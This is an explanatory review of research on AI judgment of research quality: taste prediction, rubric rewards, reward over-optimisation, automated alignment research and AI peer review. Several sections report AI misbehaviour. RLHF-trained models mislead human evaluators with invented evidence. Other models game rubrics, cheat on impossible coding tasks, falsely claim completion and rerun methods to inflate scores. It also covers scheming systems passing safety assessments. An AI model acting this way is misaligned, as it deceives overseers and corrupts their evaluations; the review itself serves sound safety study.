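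Gong and colleagues argue that if such surface cues were enough, untrained models would have done better than chance. This doesn't follow, because an untrained model has not learned which topics go with which tier. When they shortened the pitches to 40 to 60 words, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, which they take as evidence that the model does not depend on surface features. But a shortened pitch still reveals its topic. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have relied heavily on the framing that the shortening removed.

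Journals' preferences surely include some real standards of quality, so both explanations could be partly right. But the comparison of 59.2% with 41.6% doesn't show that the model is a better judge of ideas than editors. Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit. Matching pitches by topic across tiers would show how much of the model's advantage remains without topic differences.

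### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier used this kind of matching with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their models read the titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and chose a paper, and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. The best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting a pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders.

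Accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs with closely matched topics, so famous authors and fashionable subjects can't explain all of the improvement. However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so the training helped a smaller model catch up with a stronger one but gave it little ability that the stronger model lacked.

Citations reflect the choices of many readers rather than those of the few editors and referees who decide what a journal publishes. But Trehan and Chopra argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) that citations and journal decisions both capture visibility and prestige more than quality. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that methods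 for generating data go out of date faster. That is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't show which paper is better.

Training on citations also made the judge better at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review scores, raising its accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. Reviewers and citing authors must therefore share some preferences that show in titles and abstracts. Review scores are so noisy that even a perfect judge of quality would pick the submission with the higher average score in only about 80% of randomly chosen pairs. The trained judge did better than that, so the test pairs probably had unusually large gaps in score.

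Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train a system that proposes research ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained system's ideas to those of the untrained system 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. So most of the gain came from training against a language model's opinion and did not depend on the judge having learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and expert ratings of AI ideas have fallen before once researchers tried them.

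### One person's taste

A model of a whole field's preferences can misjudge what a particular researcher would choose. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to learn the tastes of seven researchers in quantum algorithms from 15 comparisons each. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality. It starts with general weights for combining the scores, adjusts the weights to fit the researcher's choices, and adds rules for cases that the weights get wrong.

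On ten new pairs per researcher, the system scored 0.693. A score of 1 means predicting every choice correctly, and choices made with more confidence count for more. The general model, which had no information about the individual, scored 0.680, a difference of about one choice over 70 test pairs. With a weaker language model, personal data raised the score more, from 0.538 to 0.613.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the personalised system predicted more of these choices than adjusted weights alone did. Individual taste therefore probably exists, but 15 comparisons are too few to learn much of it. Because the researchers did not judge the same pairs twice, it is unclear how much of the system's error came from taste it had not learned and how much from inconsistent choices. The general model is also an odd baseline, because its training data came from a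 panel of language models rather than a population of scientists.

Trehan and Chopra test whether models choose the next step that a paper's own authors recommended, which avoids relying on citations or journals. Eight models did so in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs, counting only choices that stayed the same when the two options were swapped. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, picked the authors' option 61.1% of the time. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct, so a model that disagrees with it may have different but not worse taste.

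### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also write an expert's standards down and reward a model for meeting them. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, mostly based on a reference answer. A judge model then checks an answer against the rubric. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

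One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each): using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, a cautious fraction of the 780 that the formula gives. Three important criteria (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and a pitfall to avoid (0.9) bring the total to 5.3. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 0.81 (4.3 / 5.3), higher than the 0.70 (3.7 / 5.3) for an answer that gives the right dose but neither explains why it is partial nor warns about overcorrection.

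Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge model read the rubric and then gave a single overall score. They trained a small model this way and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
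| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points on HealthBench, and using both added 12. HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics. But on multiple-choice science questions, which don't need a rubric to grade, a similar model trained on science rubrics did up to 7% better than one trained on overall ratings.

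An expert can read and correct written criteria, which she can't do with the numbers inside a reward model. Written criteria also help weaker judge models the most. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes systems that use them even where answers can be checked, for example to penalise a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument.

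But a rubric contains only what its author thought of, so a model trained on it gains nothing by avoiding an unlisted flaw, even one that an expert with taste might notice. Using one fixed list of criteria for every question worked worse than writing a separate rubric for each, because the fixed list missed what mattered in each case. Removing the list of pitfalls from the AI-written rubrics made no difference to the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the rubrics failed to anticipate the mistakes models make.

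### What a correct prediction shows

A model that predicts held-out ratings, journal tiers or citations has learned to reproduce a community's judgments. How well it judges quality depends on how good those judgments are and on where it disagrees with them. Suppose a panel picks the better of two ideas 65% of the time, and a model agrees with the panel 85% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if every disagreement is a new mistake, to 80%, if every disagreement corrects one of the panel's mistakes.

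A model can be a better judge than the people it learned from, as Goldberg's formulas were better than the clinicians they were modeled on. Testing how often the model agrees with those people can't reveal this, because every time it corrects one of their mistakes, the disagreement counts as an error.

For some purposes, only the verdict matters. An author deciding where to submit a paper wants to know which journals would accept it, whether or not those journals have good taste. Gong and colleagues propose a more ambitious use, in which journals quickly accept or reject the submissions with the most confident model predictions and leave the rest to human reviewers. In the most confident tenth of predictions, the predicted tier was correct 94.6% of the time on average.

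They also recommend regular retraining because standards change. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many recent pitches in the top tier. But if journals had used the models to choose papers, the new training data would include the models' own choices. Retraining could then reinforce any biases the models had learned, and their measured accuracy might even rise.

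## What happens when AI output is optimised for expert approval

A reviewer who catches most ordinary flaws can still approve every flawed plan that someone has reworked to win her approval, as in the earlier example of the 20 flawed plans. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any process that keeps what she approves and discards what she rejects will leave mainly the mistakes she tends to miss. AI developers can select for approval far more heavily than a human author can, because a reward model can score thousands of drafts, while an author may revise a paper a few times.

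### The best of a thousand

Suppose an expert's rating of an output is its quality plus a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, that all experts in the field share. Quality and bias are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating is about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a rating is real. With both means at zero, it is

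expected quality = rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of bias)

Quality and bias have equal variance here, so each contributes about 2.3 of the winner's 4.6 rating. A judge without the bias would have chosen an output with a quality of 3.24. Checking a random sample of outputs would not reveal how much the rating overstates the winner's quality, because the bias averages zero across all outputs.

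Adding judges with the same bias changes nothing, because each of them rates the winner at 4.6 and their average is therefore also 4.6. Ten judges with independent biases would do much better, choosing an output with a quality of about 3.1 and an average bias of only 0.3. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal a shared error, because every score would be the same if quality were lower and the shared error higher by the same amount.

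In this example, choosing from more outputs always improves the winner's quality, though only half as fast as its rating. That changes if the bias has a heavier tail than quality, meaning that most outputs have a small bias but a few have an enormous one. The last column below uses a heavy-tailed bias with the same variance as before (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom):

| Outputs to choose from | Winner's quality, normal bias | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed bias |
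|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed bias, choosing from 1,000 outputs instead of 100 halves the winner's quality. In a very large search, the winner has an extremely large bias and is hardly better than an output picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of both results. As the rating required for selection rises, expected quality falls back to the average if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, and grows without limit if the tail is light enough. Kwa et al. assume that quality and error are independent, though they doubt this is true in practice. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they did not test human experts.

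### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges and counting its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. When they selected the best of *n* answers, the true reward followed the formula

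true reward = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from what the original model would usually write (it is the square root of the KL divergence). α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where over-optimisation has cancelled half the gain that α alone would have produced. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot make the true reward fall, so the smaller models' errors must have been of another kind.

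More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation risks doing harm. If all the comparisons are relevant to the task, going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%.

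Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against a group of AI evaluators at first became more accurate at school mathematics, but with further training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

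### Misleading human evaluators

The experiments by Gao and Aouad treat a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they measure errors in copying a judge, not the judge's own errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judges on tasks with known answers. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged each model's output from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

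After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Their acceptance of faulty programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

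The programming result partly follows from the experiment's design. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The question-answering result is stronger evidence, because its reward models were trained on ordinary human preferences and on evaluations made without a time limit. But the evaluators in the experiment had only three minutes per question, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students rather than specialists in the passages' subjects. Experts with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but it is unknown how many they would still have missed. The models were also far weaker than current ones.

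### Exploiting rubrics

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without producing better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using another AI model to check each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the same answers.

With a weak checker, many apparent improvements were false. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak checker had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a strong checker, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. A common mistake by the weak checker was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

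A second problem arose even with the strong checker. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without rubrics. On scales from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

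The rubrics' contents suggest why. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. With this weighting, a longer answer had more chances to score points and lost little for an added mistake. All the judges were AI models and could share a bias against long answers, but the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

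Two later papers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

### How safety research could mislead without deceit

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to a plan for making very advanced AI safe, in which each generation of AI systems does much of the research on whether the next is safe. Their argument has five steps:

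1. Before deploying a new system, developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Producing the assessment requires judgments that people get systematically wrong. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to decide what honesty tests or experiments on weaker models imply about it. They also have to combine many findings whose errors may be related.
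3. The assessment will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems did the research.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the ones that people notice, and AI systems also make mistakes that no human would, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may use arguments that people cannot follow.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors. Here, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

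If all five steps hold, developers could be sincerely confident in a dangerous system even though the AI researchers never tried to deceive them.

There is good evidence from other fields that expert reviewers miss many errors. Reviewers of medical papers, for example, missed about two thirds of the errors that researchers had planted. The evidence that misleading work by AI models gets past reviewers is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Researchers caught those cases, so they are evidence that models produce misleading work but not that it gets past reviewers. The experiment by Wen and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because training made errors harder for people to catch.

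Related errors can undermine an assessment even if every paper is sound. Suppose developers think a system is as likely to be scheming as not. It then passes ten tests. A safe system would always pass each test, while a scheming one would pass it half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly change it. AI researchers with the same training may share more of these assumptions than human researchers do.

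Safety research differs from most other work on AI because direct feedback can be too dangerous to collect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with virtual money, then real money, and learn from the losses. Researchers cannot safely deploy a superintelligent system to find out whether it is misaligned, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the research looks good to experts.

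### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks much of alignment research is among the kinds of research that people are good at evaluating. He distinguishes three types of work by how people can check it. The first aims to improve a number, such as a test score. In the second, which he calls normal science, people check ideas against experiments or proofs. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

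Carlsmith considers the record of normal science fairly strong, because experts have reached wide agreement and made clear progress. Many alignment experiments resemble normal science and have advantages over biology, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where disagreements last and experts have a weaker record.

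Carlsmith hopes that AI systems could first automate the experimental work and then use it to improve how people check conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists outside that specialty can use the system to reach the same results. Checking is easier because Carlsmith aims for AI systems that match the best human researchers, not ones whose work is beyond human understanding.

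The two accounts have a lot in common. Carlsmith also treats deliberate sabotage as a separate problem. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also accepts that developers may not get a second chance if the assessment is wrong. He notes that people usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may not be able to assume this of an AI system.

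Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues differ on how much can go wrong before the final assessment. Carlsmith thinks evaluating experimental alignment research is about as hard as evaluating biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues think even routine experiments involve judgments that affect the final assessment, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. They also think science owes much of its good record to repeatedly correcting mistakes, and that alignment research cannot safely rely on doing the same.

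Both can be right about different claims. If an AI doing research reports that a training method makes today's model more honest, another team can repeat the experiment and find a mistake. But repeating it on today's model won't settle whether the method will keep working on a much more capable one. Carlsmith's optimism is well founded for claims that can be checked by repeating an experiment. Whether it extends to claims about more capable models depends on how well results from weaker models have predicted the behaviour of stronger ones, which researchers can measure each time a new generation appears.

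### Replacing approval with measurements

Another response is to give automated researchers targets that a computer can score, so their work doesn't have to please a human reviewer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, took this approach to ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model out of the behaviour.

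Each method's score came from three to five public benchmarks. The agents did not see the test questions, and a method scored nothing if it failed to improve any one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. They then tested the best methods under conditions the agents had not optimised for: a benchmark the agents did not know about, open-ended conversations with an AI auditor called Petri, and larger models.

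The leading method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits. Using several benchmarks mattered because improvements from optimising for only one did not carry over to other tests.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores partly reflects luck, as in the example of the best of 1,000 outputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

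Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent reran the same method hoping for a higher score. One such rerun reached the top three for its problem, though none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would.

The check on general abilities was also too imprecise, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed it, even though the ability to follow detailed instructions fell for every one, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably achieved some of their gain in safety by weakening this ability.

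With measurable targets, experts use their judgment in advance to decide what counts as deception and which test measures it, instead of judging each piece of research as it arrives. This lets them examine a test carefully before anyone has optimised for it. In this study, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. But if the test misses something important, every method the agents develop will have the same gap.

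Chen and colleagues say their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how models behave in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their approach cannot address a failure that nobody has built a test for. Their results support Carlsmith's view that AI systems can do useful experimental work on safety, but do not show whether one can infer from such results that a more capable system is safe, which is the step that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

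Developers can test a benchmark by checking whether models that score better on it also misbehave less in use. They could do this now for common problems such as flattery by comparing scores with a sample of real conversations. To test a benchmark this way for a rare failure that could cause a catastrophe, they would have to wait for the event it is supposed to help prevent.

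## Using AI to help experts judge

Experts miss errors partly because they are short of time and do not know every field a piece of work draws on. AI systems can help with both. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge well unaided. Three such methods are having an AI critique the work, having two AI systems debate it, and splitting the judgment into smaller questions. All three give the expert something easier to judge than the whole work, but they fail if she cannot judge that either.

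### Critics, debates and smaller questions

An *AI critic* reads the work and lists possible flaws. The expert checks each criticism against the work, dismisses the false alarms and reaches a verdict. She no longer has to find the flaws, but she must still judge whether each criticism is correct and how much it matters.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge on teaching videos, one of which put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 human experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. Anyone can look up the right stage in a textbook, so this criticism was much easier to check than to come up with. An expert has far less to check when an AI critic calls a research question unimportant.

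OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments until a human judge picks a winner. Suppose one system argues that a trial shows a drug works. The other objects that the treated patients were healthier to begin with. The first replies that the analysis corrected for this, and the second responds that the correction left out age. The judge now only has to check whether age is on the list of variables the analysis corrected for.

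Debate between two AI systems relies on a false answer having a weak point that the opposing system can expose. The judge must settle the last step in dispute without being swayed by whichever side sounds more confident. If the debate ends in a disagreement about how much the result matters, she still faces the fuzzy question she started with. And if both systems share a mistaken assumption, neither will challenge it.

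In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories they had not read. These judges were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% of the time after a debate between two models that had the text. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could check the arguments against real passages. The judges lacked only the text and could have answered the questions by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which an expert cannot follow the argument she is judging.

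*Decomposition* splits a judgment into smaller questions, has people or AI systems answer each one, and combines the answers. Someone must still judge whether each answer is right and whether the questions cover everything important, and decide how to combine the answers. Small errors also add up. If a reviewer judges each step of a ten-step argument correctly 95% of the time, and her errors are independent, she gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

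Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe an AI system that reviews a paper in five stages, each looking for one kind of flaw, and then writes and criticises a combined review. They had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers and compared the staged system with a single instruction to review the paper:

| What the planted error affected | Caught with one instruction | Caught by the staged system |
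|---|---|---|
| The paper's story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The staged system could also run code and search the web, so splitting the task may not explain the whole gain. Some detected errors were also lost when the answers were combined. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

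Splitting the work among three AI agents helped less in Dong and colleagues' system. The average error was 0.55 points on a five-point scale, the same as when one agent did everything. But the three-agent version used more of the scale and left notes that an expert could inspect.

### Do experts correct the assistant or follow it?

In *EduPanel*'s main experiment, 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each quality, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

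When the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them. However, a researcher had set the correct scores partly by reading the AI's comments, which favours experts who moved towards the AI. Measured against several summaries of the experts' own first scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Nobody rescored the videos without AI help, so a second look alone might have been enough to produce the improvement. The main rater of the philosophical critiques thought a second look was mostly enough for her.

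The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted wrong scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 51% of undeserved praise but 40% of undeserved criticism, and 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point ones. Many real mistakes would be harder to spot, because Dong and colleagues kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video.

Experts who could spot a bad score did not necessarily act on it. They revised 17% of their own scores when the AI's score was correct and 21% when the researchers had planted an error in it. It is unclear how many of the revisions in the second group followed the error. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised scores did, or about 11 of the 312 scores with a planted error. But they report the matching figure for correct AI scores as a share of all scores, revised or not. If the 17% is also a share of all scores, about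 50 of the roughly 65 revisions followed the error.

On either reading, the experts mostly kept their original scores, so they ignored good advice as well as bad. Having already committed to a score probably made them less willing to change it. An expert who sees the AI's verdict first has no earlier opinion to defend, and this experiment cannot show how often she would follow that verdict.

### AI reviews against paid experts

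*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews were 134 reports on 124 manuscripts, written between 2019 and 2026 for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

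Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In one review, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per manuscript.

GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews. For each manuscript, it first identified which of seven areas applied: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored each from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times.

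King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area and the judge. Judges based the overall ranking on the two reviews alone. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

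Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments. The editors all judged the same ten pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 30 separate comparisons would be. But the human reviews got only four votes, so the AI review must have won a majority in at least eight of the ten pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, that would happen about 5% of the time.

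In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the geneticist Heng Li (2026) objects that the editors had not read the manuscripts as closely as the authors or a dedicated reviewer would, so they could not judge the reviews' scientific depth. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because a reader who hasn't studied the paper may be more impressed by ten sensible suggestions about wording than by one sentence that identifies a fatal flaw, even though that sentence is more useful.

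Li also distrusts an AI judge, because AI systems judge alike. He cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. That finding bears only indirectly on King and Worthington, whose AI judge assessed reviews rather than papers. King and Worthington cite evidence that AI models can prefer AI-written text, so they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead, which makes a preference for style an unlikely explanation. The lead could still reflect criteria that both models share for a good review, such as covering every section of the paper.

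Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, repeats complaints that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the manuscripts' subjects. He also says that an AI invented the criteria. This seems wrong, because GPT-5.5 only chose which of the seven existing areas applied.

AI has a smaller advantage, or none, when judges read the reviews more closely. The makers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, had expert scientists judge every point in each review. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, which is impressive because that reviewer was the best of several. Li cites another 2026 study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors may prefer reviews that require less work from them.

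King and Worthington's results are good evidence that AI can write feedback that experienced editors find useful. King and Worthington did not measure whether the feedback improved the papers. They also did not ask their reviewers to decide whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the study does not test AI judgment of what deserves publication.

### One AI review for every paper

The staged system that Biswas and colleagues tested had already reviewed papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Producing all of them took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

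Authors and committee members gave 5,834 survey responses, each rating one human or AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine qualities, with the largest differences for finding technical errors (0.67 points), raising points nobody had considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may have been kinder to the AI reviews because these could not recommend rejection, and all respondents knew which reviews were the AI's.

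Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. Others were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. Similarly, the system caught 76% of the planted errors that affected correctness but only 45% of those that affected significance. AI apparently helps most where the ground truth is in the manuscript, and less with the judgments on which experts disagree most. Models had similar trouble with the research proposals in TASTE.

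Another conference, ICML 2026, ran a randomised experiment on letting reviewers use AI themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that allowing limited AI help made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, confidence or decisions. The experiment probably understates AI's effect on reviews, because 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers who were not allowed to use AI admitted using it. It also did not measure whether the decisions were right.

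### Consistency and manipulation

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times on 56.5% of papers. Two others did so on about a third.

Voss takes this as a failure, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally hard, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would give it ten times in a row on only about 54% of papers. Scores also stayed within one point on 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model, so there was little occasion noise.

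Different models disagree much more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave six AI reviewers the same 150 papers. The strictest gave an average score of 3.95 and the most generous 8.43, and the correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When the researchers planted one flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Human reviewers of medical papers caught about 30% of planted errors, so an AI critic can be better or worse than a typical referee, depending on the model.

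Single models can still match human opinion well. On 99 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5's ranking correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. With so few papers, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

Adding more models to a panel helps less than one would expect. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Together, the eight models still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

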